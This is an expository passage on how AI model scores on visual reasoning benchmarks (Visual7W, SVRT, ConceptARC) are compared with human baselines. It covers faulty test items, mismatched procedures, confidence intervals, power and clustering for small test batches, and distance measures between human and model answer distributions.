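Participants also practised before the test. LeGris and colleagues showed them an animated example, had them solve it and then gave them a quiz on the instructions, which they could retake as often as they liked. During the test, participants learned after each attempt whether it was correct. About 8% of their wrong second and third submissions repeated an earlier wrong grid, until the researchers changed the interface to block repeats. These details affect how much a second or third attempt helps.

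Researchers disagree about which people a human baseline should represent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested with the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. Few of the studies described here come close to this, because many rely on students or online workers.

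*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects that human baselines can imply that a standard or average human exists. A sample of the whole world would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so an AI system would reach "human level" more easily than with a sample of healthy, educated adults. The paper recommends comparing people and AI systems on several separate abilities. The objection is fair but applies mainly to broad claims about human level. A statement such as "GPT-4V scored below 12 science graduates on these 600 questions" doesn't assume that an average human exists.

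### Faulty questions in Visual7W

A human score can also be low because the test is faulty. Visual7W has 327,939 multiple-choice questions about photographs, and its 2016 paper reported that people answered 96.6% correctly. *On the Human-level Performance of Visual Question Answering* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the human experiment with 100 questions of each of six types. Twelve people with backgrounds in science took part, and two of them answered each question. GPT-4V then answered the same 600 questions.

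| Question type | People, 2016 | People, repeat | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| what | 96.5% | 96.0% | 86% |
| who | 96.5% | 93.5% | 86% |
| why | 92.7% | 91.0% | 84% |
| how | 94.2% | 86.5% | 65% |
| where | 96.7% | 84.5% | 82% |
| when | 94.4% or 96.7% | 80.0% | 79% |

Zhou and colleagues give two figures for the original score on "when" questions, 94.4% in their text and 96.7% in their table. Either way, the score fell by at least 14 points. Scores on "where" and "how" questions also fell clearly, while scores on the other three types changed little.

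The new participants gave 137 wrong answers out of 1,200. Zhou and colleagues checked these by hand, attributed three to carelessness and judged the rest very reasonable. In most cases, the option marked wrong was also a good answer. One question asks where a drink is, and both "in a glass" and "on the table" fit the picture. Another asks when a man will stop laughing, which nobody could know from a photograph. Sometimes the official answer was wrong. For a picture with at least seven kites, it was five, and none of the options was correct.

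The faults arise because crowd workers wrote Visual7W's wrong options from the question and the right answer, without seeing the photograph, and the options were not checked. An option that seems wrong without the photograph may well be true of it, especially for questions about places and times.

This explains why the new participants lost points, but not why the original participants scored so high on questions from the same collection. Zhou and colleagues could not investigate those high scores because the original answers are not public. They also lacked some details of the original procedure, so their procedure was not identical.

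The new baseline makes GPT-4V look much closer to people. Averaged over the six types, the model scored 80.3%, about 15 points below the 2016 participants but only 8 below the new ones. It nearly matched people on "where" and "when" questions. It fell furthest behind on "how" questions, most of which are "how many" questions, so counting was probably the main problem.

GPT-4V's mistakes also fit this explanation. It got 18 "where" questions and 35 "how" questions wrong, and at least one of the two participants also missed 10 of those "where" questions but only 8 of the "how" questions. Many of its "where" errors may therefore be due to the questions, while most of its "how" errors are due to the model. A model that scored 95% on "when" questions might not understand the pictures better than people do, but only be better at predicting which of two reasonable answers the question writers had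 in mind.

### Different procedures for people and models

Comparisons are also difficult when people and models do different versions of a task. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4V on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT). The test has 23 hidden rules about abstract shapes, such as that two shapes in a picture are the same. The solver sees pictures marked as following or breaking a rule, then classifies a new one. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

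GPT-4V received between one and nine marked pictures and then classified one more. The human data came from an earlier experiment, in which people classified one picture after another and learned the right answer each time. They stopped after seven correct answers in a row, so the fastest learners never saw an eighth or ninth picture. Fu and colleagues counted these missing answers as correct.

Suppose, as an invented example, that six of ten people stop after seven pictures, and two of the other four get the eighth right. Using only the observed answers gives 50%, which is too low because the best people are missing. Counting the six as correct gives 80%. If they would have been right 90% of the time, the true figure is 74%. Counting them as correct is therefore better than ignoring the missing answers, but it still slightly overstates human accuracy.

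To check whether the procedure mattered, Fu and colleagues also tested GPT-4V the way people were tested. It classified pictures one at a time, with feedback, until it had seven correct answers in a row or had made 34 attempts. At least half of the people reached seven in a row by the ninth picture, while GPT-4V did so 8.7% of the time. Guessing would succeed only 1.6% of the time, so GPT-4V was learning something, but much less reliably than people. The assumption about missing answers therefore can't be the main reason for the human advantage. The procedures still differed in that GPT-4V could refer back only to its last nine classifications, while people's earlier examples stayed on the screen.

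The same study has another mismatch, in a test that uses photographs of people interacting with objects, such as riding a bicycle. The standard procedure provides 12 labeled examples, but GPT-4V could receive only ten images at once, so it got nine examples and the picture to classify. Fu and colleagues also left out 521 of the 1,670 problems they had sampled because they triggered content restrictions. They took the human score from the paper that introduced the test, so the two scores are not based on exactly the same problems.

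### What researchers should report, and the cost

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should disclose about tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It is a standard for reports on new models, but its guidance on human baselines suits visual reasoning tests equally well. Under the standard, developers should describe who the participants were and how they were recruited, give statistics on their performance, and explain how the human test differed from the model's. They should also describe how they elicited the participants' performance, which would include details such as pay and time limits.

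McCaslin and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by K. Wei and colleagues on the common failing of saying that a model scored "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. By this standard, readers need to know who the participants were and what procedure they followed before comparing a model's score with the 96.6% human score on Visual7W.

The main objection is cost. Moskvichev and colleagues could afford only about 8 to 14 people per item, too few to score any single item precisely. Base pay of $10 each for everyone in the study by LeGris and colleagues would come to about $17,300, while sending GPT-4V a thousand images cost $7.65.

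Long tasks are even more expensive. *TasteVal* paid 24 experts for between 4 and 16 hours of background reading each before the tasks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build and improve AI agents, had two people attempt each task, with a suggested limit of four hours. They could use an AI coding assistant, so their scores measure people working with AI. *AppSci-Bench* notes that human baselines are rare in tests of this kind.

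McCaslin and colleagues let developers who can't feasibly provide a baseline explain why and offer another point of comparison. This is reasonable for tasks that take experts days, but less so for picture puzzles that take about a minute. It also takes little effort after a study to describe the participants and procedure and to save each person's answers, including the wrong first attempts. Because Moskvichev and colleagues had saved their participants' answers, Beger and colleagues could calculate the 73% without recruiting anyone.

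## How much a small batch can show

GPT-4V solved 12 of ConceptARC's 48 minimal items. If Moskvichev and colleagues had written 48 other items of the same difficulty, the model might have solved 9 or 16 of them. A score from a small batch therefore needs a margin of error, and so does the difference between two such scores.

### From a score to an interval

Suppose a solver has the same probability p of answering every item correctly, and its answers are independent of one another. Each item scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is p. The variance, or average squared distance from the expected score, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent items add up, so the number of correct answers out of n has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get an accuracy divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1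 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far a batch's accuracy tends to fall from p. GPT-4V's true p is unknown, so the usual method substitutes the observed accuracy, 0.25. For 48 items, that gives √(0.25 × 0.75 / 48) = 0.0625, or 6.25 percentage points. Because n is inside the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

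Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that every language model test score be reported with its standard error. Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger imaginary pool, so the score estimates accuracy on the whole pool. For the minimal items, the pool would be all the equally simple puzzles that the makers of ConceptARC might have written. The makers did not choose their puzzles at random, so the standard error accounts for chance variation but not for any bias in their choices.

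When a batch has many items, its accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The textbook 95% confidence interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for GPT-4V is 13% to 37%.

This calculation uses the observed score to find the standard error, although the standard error depends on the true accuracy. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, corrects this. It contains every value of p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from that same p. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two ends, where p̂ is the observed score and z is 1.96:

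(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A score of 12 out of 48, or 25%, has a Wilson interval of 15% to 39%. If the true accuracy were 15%, the standard error would be about 5 points, so a score of 25% would be just under two standard errors above the true accuracy.

The textbook method fails for a single concept, which has only three minimal items. If a solver gets all three right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that the solver never makes a mistake. The exact interval, proposed by Clopper and Pearson in 1934, uses the probability of the result directly. Its lower end is the accuracy p at which a solver would get all three right only 2.5% of the time. Solving p³ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.29, so the interval runs from 29% to 100%.

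Scores for single concepts are therefore nearly useless in a batch like this. A solver with a 25% chance on every item would still get a perfect score on at least one of the 16 concepts 22% of the time. It would also score zero on about seven concepts, which could be mistaken for specific weaknesses.

### Two equal solvers on ten items

Small batches also produce large score gaps between solvers of equal ability. Suppose two solvers each answer ten items, with a 70% chance of getting each item right. The probability that a solver gets exactly k items right is C(10, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of ten. Seven is the most likely score, but a solver gets it only 27% of the time.

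The two solvers tie 19% of the time, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible score. A similar sum shows that they differ by exactly one item 34% of the time. In the other 46% of cases they differ by at least two items, or 20 percentage points. They differ by 30 points or more in 22% of all cases.

Suppose a researcher gives both solvers five batches of 10 items, each with a different kind of puzzle. The chance that all five gaps stay below 20 points is 0.537⁵, or 4.5%, so at least one gap reaches 20 points more than 95% of the time. The researcher could easily report that one solver is better at counting, for example. If the researcher pools the 50 items instead, the gap reaches 20 points only about 4% of the time.

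Some early GPT-4V results came from batches not much larger than this. On Wu and colleagues' 20 VQAv2 questions, GPT-4V answered 16 correctly and Qwen-VL-Chat answered 15. The Wilson intervals are 58% to 92% for GPT-4V and 53% to 89% for Qwen-VL-Chat, so the result doesn't show which model is better at such questions.

### Comparing two prompts item by item

When two solvers answer the same items, researchers can use a paired comparison. Items that both solve or both miss don't help show which solver is better, so the exact McNemar test uses only the items that one solves and the other misses.

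In the study by Mitchell and colleagues, GPT-4V solved five minimal items only when the prompt had no solved example, and four others only when it had one. If the two prompts were equally good, each of these nine items would be equally likely to favour either prompt. The p-value is the probability, on that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Nine items can't split more evenly than five to four, so the p-value is 1.

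One prompt would have had to win at least eight of the nine items to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, since a seven-to-two split would have given a p-value of 0.18 and an eight-to-one split 0.04. For tests with 15 to 100 items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the mid-p version of the test, which is less cautious because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. With this version, the p-value for GPT-4V's two prompts is 0.75, and a seven-to-two split would give 0.11, still above the threshold.

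Pairing also makes the estimate of the difference more precise. GPT-4V's scores with the two prompts differed by 2.1 points. Treating them as results from unrelated sets of items gives a standard error of 8.7 points for the difference. Using the item-by-item results brings it down to 6.2 points, because the model tended to solve the same items with both prompts. Miller gives the general formula, in which r is the correlation between the two solvers' scores across items:

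SE² of the difference = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

Here r is 0.49. If the two prompts had succeeded on unrelated items, r would be zero and pairing would gain nothing.

### How many items a comparison needs

A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed to reach the threshold plus another 0.84 so that the result passes it four times out of five.

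Suppose one solver's true accuracy is 70% and the other's is 80%, and they answer separate sets of items. The number of items each of them needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

With 48 items each, the test has only about 21% power, so it would miss this ten-point difference nearly four times out of five. If both solvers answer the same items and their results correlate at 0.5, about 147 items are enough.

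*BudgetBench* (2026), a protocol for comparing ways of managing an AI agent's memory, recommends 100 or more items per family of tasks and treats 30 to 50 as enough only for coarse comparisons with wide intervals. Even with 100 items each, two solvers tested on separate sets, with accuracies around 70% to 80%, would have to differ by about 17 points for the comparison to have 80% power.

Miller applies the same formula to scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, and calculates that a paired comparison needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference. That calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the two models' scores. But Miller's stated assumptions, evenly spread scores and a correlation of 0.5, give a variance of 1/12, which reduces the number of questions needed to about 727. Most early GPT-4V tests had far fewer questions than either figure.

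### Items, participants and runs

The result of comparing GPT-4V with people depends partly on chance, because it varies with which items are chosen, which people take part and how the model happens to reply. Collecting more items, participants or replies does little to reduce the uncertainty from the other two sources.

Miller separates the effect of the items from that of the model's randomness. Items differ in difficulty, so the model's chance of success varies between them. The model may also succeed on an item in one run and fail on it in the next. The variance of the score is the sum of the variance between items and the average variance within an item, divided by the number of items. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first variance is 1/12 and the second is 1/6.

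Running each item K times divides the second part of the variance by K and leaves the first part unchanged. In this example, two runs reduce the total variance by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and more runs can reduce it by at most two-thirds. For 48 items, the standard error is 7.2 points with a single run and cannot fall below 4.2 points, however many runs are added.

In the same example, treating ten runs of 48 items as 480 separate items would give a standard error of 2.3 points, half the correct figure of 4.6.

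Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce the variance. On true-or-false questions with the same even spread of chances, a model at temperature zero gets each question right every time or wrong every time. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

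Researchers have to check which source of uncertainty is larger in each study. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which tests language models on a weighted sample from a large dataset, reports variation between runs separately from uncertainty from sampling items. Neither was consistently larger across the models.

For human scores, participants take the place of runs, but one person's answers may depend on one another, since a careless participant may fail several items. The human score of 95% on the minimal items comes from 482 people, most of whom answered three items each, though an early group answered only two. The margin of error would be about 1 point either way if all these answers were independent, and about 2 points if each person got all their items right or all of them wrong.

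That margin only describes how other people would do on these same 48 items. Testing thousands more people on them would not show how people do on minimal puzzles in general. A precise average also doesn't imply precise figures for single items. When 10 out of 10 people solve a regular ConceptARC item, the Wilson interval for its true success rate still runs from 72% to 100%.

### Three test grids from one puzzle

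All these calculations assume that items are independent, but ConceptARC's 480 items come from 160 puzzles with three test grids each. A solver will probably get all three grids right or all three wrong, depending on whether it works out the puzzle's rule. The second and third grids therefore add less information than two new puzzles would.

The 48 minimal items have the same structure. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025), which describes a program for solving such puzzles, counts 16 minimal puzzles, one for each concept, with three test grids each. Mitchell and colleagues describe the items as three minimal tasks for each concept, but this doesn't have to mean 48 unrelated puzzles, because they also call each of the 480 regular test grids a "task".

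That program's results show how strongly successes can cluster within puzzles. It solved 25 of the 48 minimal test grids (52.1%). If its successes had been independent, it would have solved all three grids for about two of the 16 puzzles, but it did so for five (31.2%). Over the whole collection, it solved 20.5% of the grids. If those successes had been independent, it would have solved all three grids for about 1% of the puzzles, but it did so for 11.4%.

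Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such cases. The method takes every pair of items from the same cluster, multiplies their distances from the average score, and adds these products to the variance:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items from the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum includes each pair in both orders. When scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that the standard error nearly doubled (from 0.86 to 1.62 points) on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, and tripled on a reading test with many questions per passage.

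If GPT-4V's 12 correct answers came from solving all three grids in each of four puzzles, the formula would give a standard error of 10.8 points instead of 6.25. The 48 items would then provide no more information than 16 independent ones, and the Wilson interval for 4 out of 16 runs from 10% to 50%. This is a cautious range for GPT-4V's accuracy on minimal puzzles, because the interval would be narrower if the correct answers were spread over more puzzles.

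Clustering affects people differently because Moskvichev and colleagues gave each participant only one test grid from any puzzle. Someone who misunderstood a rule got one item wrong, while GPT-4V could get three wrong.

### The objection to textbook error bars

Miller's method relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the method is unsafe for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, because the intervals are usually too narrow.

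They tested this with simulations, drawing 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They counted how often each method's interval contained the true value. Even with 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval performed well, while the exact interval tended to be wider than necessary.

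Bowyer and colleagues also show the problem in real results from a 20-question test in which models type words using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some textbook intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

The main alternative to a confidence interval is a Bayesian interval. The calculation starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates those probabilities using the results. After s correct and f wrong answers, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. Unlike a confidence interval, this interval can be said to have a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, provided the starting assumption is reasonable.

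| Method | 12 of 48 correct | 3 of 3 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 13% to 37% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 15% to 39% | 44% to 100% |
| Exact | 14% to 40% | 29% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 15% to 39% | 40% to 99% |

The Bayesian method can also handle clusters. Bowyer and colleagues model each cluster as having its own accuracy, scattered around an overall accuracy. A computer draws thousands of possible values for the overall accuracy and the scatter, and gives more weight to values that make the observed results more likely. Of the methods compared in simulations of small clustered tests, including Miller's clustered standard errors, only this one gave intervals that contained the true accuracy as often as they should. In simulations of paired comparisons, a similar Bayesian model also did better than the other methods on small tests.

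The simulations give the Bayesian method an advantage by drawing the true accuracies from the same even spread that the method assumes. This guarantees that, on average, its intervals contain the true accuracy as often as they should. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other spreads, such as models that are mostly good or mostly bad. The Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the textbook ones, and often better. The Wilson interval does not assume a spread of accuracies, so this advantage does not explain its good results in the main simulation.

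Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook method works when its assumptions hold, but they give no exact sample size at which it becomes safe. Since the better methods are just as easy to run, there is little reason to use the textbook interval for a small test. For GPT-4V's score of 12 out of 48, the choice of formula moves the ends of the interval by only two or three percentage points, while clustering could move the upper end by 11.

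### A larger ConceptARC

A more direct remedy is to write more puzzles. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a program that generates puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts by combining a layout, a rule for selecting objects and an action. One layout, for example, has a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells scattered inside and outside it. Selecting the red cells inside the rectangle and recolouring them green makes a puzzle about "inside and outside".

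The researchers used it to create the ConceptARC-100 test. A reviewer found that 6.2% of the puzzles had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples, and the team corrected them. A second review judged 1,596 of the 1,600 puzzles valid, and the team revised the other four.

| | ConceptARC | ConceptARC-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles per concept | 10 | 100 |
| Test grids per puzzle | 3 | 10 |
| Test grids in total | 480 | 16,000 |
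| Margin of error for one concept, at 70% accuracy | 16 to 28 points | 3 to 9 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B, share of test grids solved | 86.7% | 63.5% |

The lower margin in each column assumes that a solver's results on different grids are independent, and the higher one assumes that a solver gets all of a puzzle's grids right or all of them wrong.

Mondorf and colleagues ran each model three times, giving it the grids as rows of digits. For the concept "inside and outside", OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 60.0% on the original 30 grids, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points between runs, and 33.8% on the 1,000 new grids, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well, but it was larger on the original grids for most models and concepts.

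A score can be a less precise estimate for new puzzles than small differences between runs suggest. The overall score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B varied by 0.1 points between runs, but the standard error from the choice of puzzles is between 0.4 and 1.2 points, depending on how strongly the grids cluster.

A larger test may also measure something slightly different. The eight language models averaged 54.4% on the original puzzles and 31.2% on the new ones, although Mondorf and colleagues judged the new ones no harder. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so recent models may have seen them in training. The new puzzles also differ in style. For counting, they show counts as coloured stripes over the grid rather than as separate bars, and Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 91% to 33%. The interval around a ConceptARC-100 score is narrow, but it applies only to puzzles from this generator.

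With ten test grids per puzzle, researchers can also check whether a model applies a rule consistently. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%. The same answers score 93%, 63% or 23%, depending on the scoring rule. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain the 23.2%, because for 68.9% of the puzzles every grid was solved by at least one model.

If Qwen3.5-27B had an independent 63.5% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten grids of a puzzle only about 1% of the time. Its successes are therefore strongly clustered, and it seems to have mastered some puzzles while getting others only partly right. The stricter all-grid score helps measure this consistency, but it also depends on the number of grids per puzzle. A model that fails one grid in twenty at random would pass 86% of puzzles with three grids and 60% of puzzles with ten, so all-grid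 scores from the two versions of ConceptARC are not comparable.

### What 48 items can settle

A small batch of puzzles is enough to show a large difference. On the minimal items, people scored 95% and GPT-4V scored 25%. Even if each puzzle counts as a single observation, the Wilson intervals are 73% to 99% for people and 10% to 50% for GPT-4V. Chance in which puzzles were chosen can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

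The gap between text and pictures is also too large to be luck. Text-only GPT-4 solved 33 items at temperature 0, and GPT-4V solved 11 with the same kind of prompt. Mitchell and colleagues do not say how many items both solved, but even if there were none, the least favourable case for the McNemar test, the 33 to 11 split gives a p-value of about 0.001. Counting each puzzle as one observation gives a difference of 46 percentage points, give or take 31.

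The batch is much less informative about small differences, such as the one between GPT-4V's two prompts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends the Bonett–Price interval for a paired difference in a test of this size. This method adds one imaginary item to each side of the split before calculating the standard error. GPT-4V's interval runs from 11 points in favour of the solved example to 15 points against it, and clustering could widen it. The example could have substantially helped or harmed the model without the test detecting it.

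A real difference may therefore still exist when a test finds "no significant difference". *BudgetBench* states that an interval that contains zero "establishes neither equality nor equivalence". This also applies to apparent ties between GPT-4V and people. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the human test on Visual7W, GPT-4V scored 79% on 100 "when" questions and people scored 80%. Without a paired analysis, the margin of error for that difference is about 10 points either way.

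To show that two solvers are about equal, researchers first have to decide how large a difference would matter, then collect enough items for the whole confidence interval to fit within that limit. Suppose the limit is five percentage points and the results from two prompts differ on 9 of every 48 items, as GPT-4V's did. Even if the observed difference in accuracy were zero, the researchers would need about 290 independent items.

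## Comparing the distribution of answers

Two solvers can be equally accurate and still give very different answers, because accuracy doesn't depend on which wrong options they pick. Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and people and a model answer in these invented proportions:

| | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Model, over many runs | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

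A model and a group of people can both score 60% on a question but make different mistakes. For example, the people who miss it might mostly choose B, perhaps because it is nearly right, while the model's wrong answers are all D, which no person chose. To see this difference, researchers have to compare answer distributions, meaning how often each possible answer occurs.

### Items, batches and runs

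A distribution can cover the answers to one item or to a whole batch. In the invented example of four block towers, three people answered "stable" 5 times out of 12 (42%). Over three runs, the model answered "stable" 10 times out of 12 (83%), answered "unstable" once and refused once. Half the towers were stable, so the batch distribution suggests that the model answers "stable" too often. On Tower 3 alone, all three people answered "unstable", while the model answered "stable" once, answered "unstable" once and refused once.

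Two solvers can have the same distribution of answers across a batch of pictures and still disagree on every picture. If 50 of 100 towers are stable, a solver that gets every tower right and one that gets every tower wrong both answer "stable" 50 times. Researchers can use the distribution across a batch to spot a favourite answer, but they need the distribution for each picture to find out whether people and a model give the same answers to the same pictures.

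The spread of answers to one item also means something different for a model than for a group of people, because all the model's runs come from a single system. Ten runs are more like one person judging the same tower ten times than like ten people each judging it once, and one person would probably give the same answer most of the time.

### Measuring the distance

Total variation distance is the simplest measure of how far apart two distributions are. If pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i and qᵢ is the model's share, then

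TVD = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

For the question above, the distance is ½ × (0 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.4. The sum is halved because it counts each misplaced answer twice, once at the option with too many answers and once at the option with too few. A distance of 0.4 means 40% of the model's answers would have to change for its distribution to match people's. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

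Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, M, which here is 60/15/5/20. With P for people and Q for the model, the formula is

JS = ½ × Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ × Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

An option with a share of zero adds nothing to that distribution's sum. People's sum is 0.3 × log₂ 2 + 0.1 × log₂ 2 = 0.4 and the model's is 0.4 × log₂ 2 = 0.4, so the divergence is 0.4. The midpoint is necessary because comparing the two distributions directly would mean dividing the model's 40% for D by people's 0%.

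The two measures agree here only because each option was either chosen equally often by people and the model or chosen by only one of them. If people split 70/30 between two options and a model splits 30/70, the total variation distance is again 0.4, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.12. The divergence gives more weight to answers that only one side gives.

Published values can be hard to compare because some researchers report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance. For the four-option question, that gives 0.63 instead of 0.4. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the abbreviation JSD for the divergence, while *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the square root.

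Researchers can also use these measures without any human data. *BUZZY* (2026) compares a model's answer preferences with and without the picture, and finds that the two tend to diverge more when the model's prediction is correct. A model that answers the same way without the picture has probably made little use of it.

Neither measure accounts for the order of answers on a scale. If every participant gives a rating of 90 and the model gives 100, the total variation distance is 1, as it would be if the model had answered 0. For ratings, *CogGym* (Wu et al.) therefore uses earth mover's distance, which also measures how far answers have to move for the two distributions to match. In this example, it is 10 points, or 0.1 of a 100-point scale.

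### One run against many people

A single run gives one answer per item, so its distribution puts 100% on one option. On the four-option question, a model that always answers A has a total variation distance of 0.4 from people. A perfect imitator would draw each answer at random in the human proportions. Its distance would be 0.4 if it drew A, 0.7 if it drew B and 0.9 if it drew C, which averages 0.54. With one run per item, the imitator therefore looks less human than a model that always gives the most common answer. Over many runs, the imitator's distance falls towards zero, while the other model's stays at 0.4.

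More runs don't help much if a model gives the same answer each time. Wu and colleagues gave 50 models the materials from 258 psychology experiments for *CogGym*, with ten runs per trial, and found little variation between runs. They therefore also asked each model to state a distribution over the possible answers. The stated distribution may reflect what the model has learned about people rather than how its own answers vary.

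Riedler and colleagues instead read the probability that each model assigned to each answer letter. This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Repeated runs, stated distributions and internal probabilities can give different results for the same model, so a reported distance is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

### Chance differences between small groups

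Two groups of people from the same population will also differ by chance. If a population splits 50/50 between two answers, the shares choosing the first answer in two groups of 20 will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. With two options, this difference is the total variation distance, so a distance of 0.13 is normal for groups with no real difference. With four equally popular options, the average rises to about 0.22. Reducing the two-option average to 0.05 would take about 127 people per group.

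Chance errors in accuracy differences tend to cancel over many items because the differences can be positive or negative. Distances are never negative, so chance errors push their average up. Averaging over more items makes the average more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

The bias is considerable in the study by Riedler and colleagues. For each of 225 photographs paired with a sentence, five people decided whether the photograph supported the sentence, contradicted it or did neither. If people in general divide evenly between two of these answers, a model with exactly the right probabilities would still be an average of 0.19 away from a group of five. The closest of 13 models averaged 0.388, so chance probably explains part of its distance but not all of it.

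One remedy is to measure how much people's answers differ from one another. In *CogGym*, Wu and colleagues repeatedly split the participants of each experiment into two random halves and compared their answers. On their scale from 0 to 1, the halves differed by 0.05 in text experiments, while the best model differed from people by 0.10. The corresponding differences were 0.07 and 0.15 for images, and 0.07 and 0.25 for videos.

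### GPT-4V's judgements about blocks, balls and astronauts

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues compared GPT-4V's answers with both people's answers and the correct ones. They gave five models, including Fuyu, a small open model, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, pictures and questions from earlier psychology experiments.

For block towers, 107 people judged the stability of each tower in 100 photographs drawn at random from a set of 516. They were right 65.6% of the time. GPT-4V did slightly better than chance. Its odds of answering "stable" were 2.6 times as high for stable towers as for unstable ones (one-sided p = 0.028). If it was equally good at recognizing both kinds, this odds ratio corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%, close to the human average.

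GPT-4V's answers predicted people's judgements poorly. The researchers measured this with R², the share of the variation in human judgements that a prediction explains. Predicting each person's judgements from GPT-4V's answers gave an R² of 0.066, while predicting them from the average of all participants gave 0.354.

The human score of 0.354 is closer to a noise ceiling, the best fit a model could be expected to reach, than to a typical person's score. An average over 107 people can show that a tower looks 60% likely to stand, while GPT-4V could only answer yes or no. A single participant's answers would also predict other people's judgements less well than the average does. Part of the gap between GPT-4V's 0.066 and the human score therefore comes from comparing one model's yes-or-no answers with an average over many people.

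The first of two causal reasoning tests used 42 computer-generated pictures of block stacks like those in the game Jenga. GPT-4V and the human participants estimated how many red blocks would fall if someone removed the grey one. GPT-4V's errors were about as large as people's, although its estimates differed significantly from the human average. They also rated how responsible the grey block was for the stack's stability, on a scale from 0 to 100, and GPT-4V's ratings fit people's only weakly.

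The second test had 18 pictures of two balls, A and B, with arrows showing their paths before and after a collision. The solver rated from 0 to 100 whether ball B would have gone through a gate if ball A had not been there. GPT-4V answered 100 every time.

Two other tasks concerned other people's goals. In one, an astronaut crosses different terrains to reach care packages, and the solver infers how hard each terrain is to cross and how much the astronaut values each package. For example, an astronaut who detours around a pink area probably finds it hard to cross. On this task, all the models' ratings were only weakly related to people's. In the other, a blue figure moves boxes to help or hinder a red figure on its way to a star, and the solver rates whether the red figure would have reached the star alone.

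| Judgement | R², GPT-4V to people | R², people to people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tower stable? | 0.066 | 0.354 |
| How responsible is the grey block? | 0.027 | 0.268 |
| Would ball B have gone through the gate? | none (always 100) | 0.698 |
| Would the red figure have reached the star? | 0.025 | 0.688 |

GPT-4V did worst, relative to people, on the counterfactual questions, where people agreed with each other most. The collision result comes from only 18 pictures and 13 people, but those people agreed enough that the pictures were probably not too ambiguous to judge.

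Schulze Buschoff and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to poor basic vision. Even Claude 3 Opus, the best at counting the Jenga blocks, was off by more than one block on average. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) states that vision language models still lack robust human-like intuitions about the physical world.

### Constant answers and the wording of the prompt

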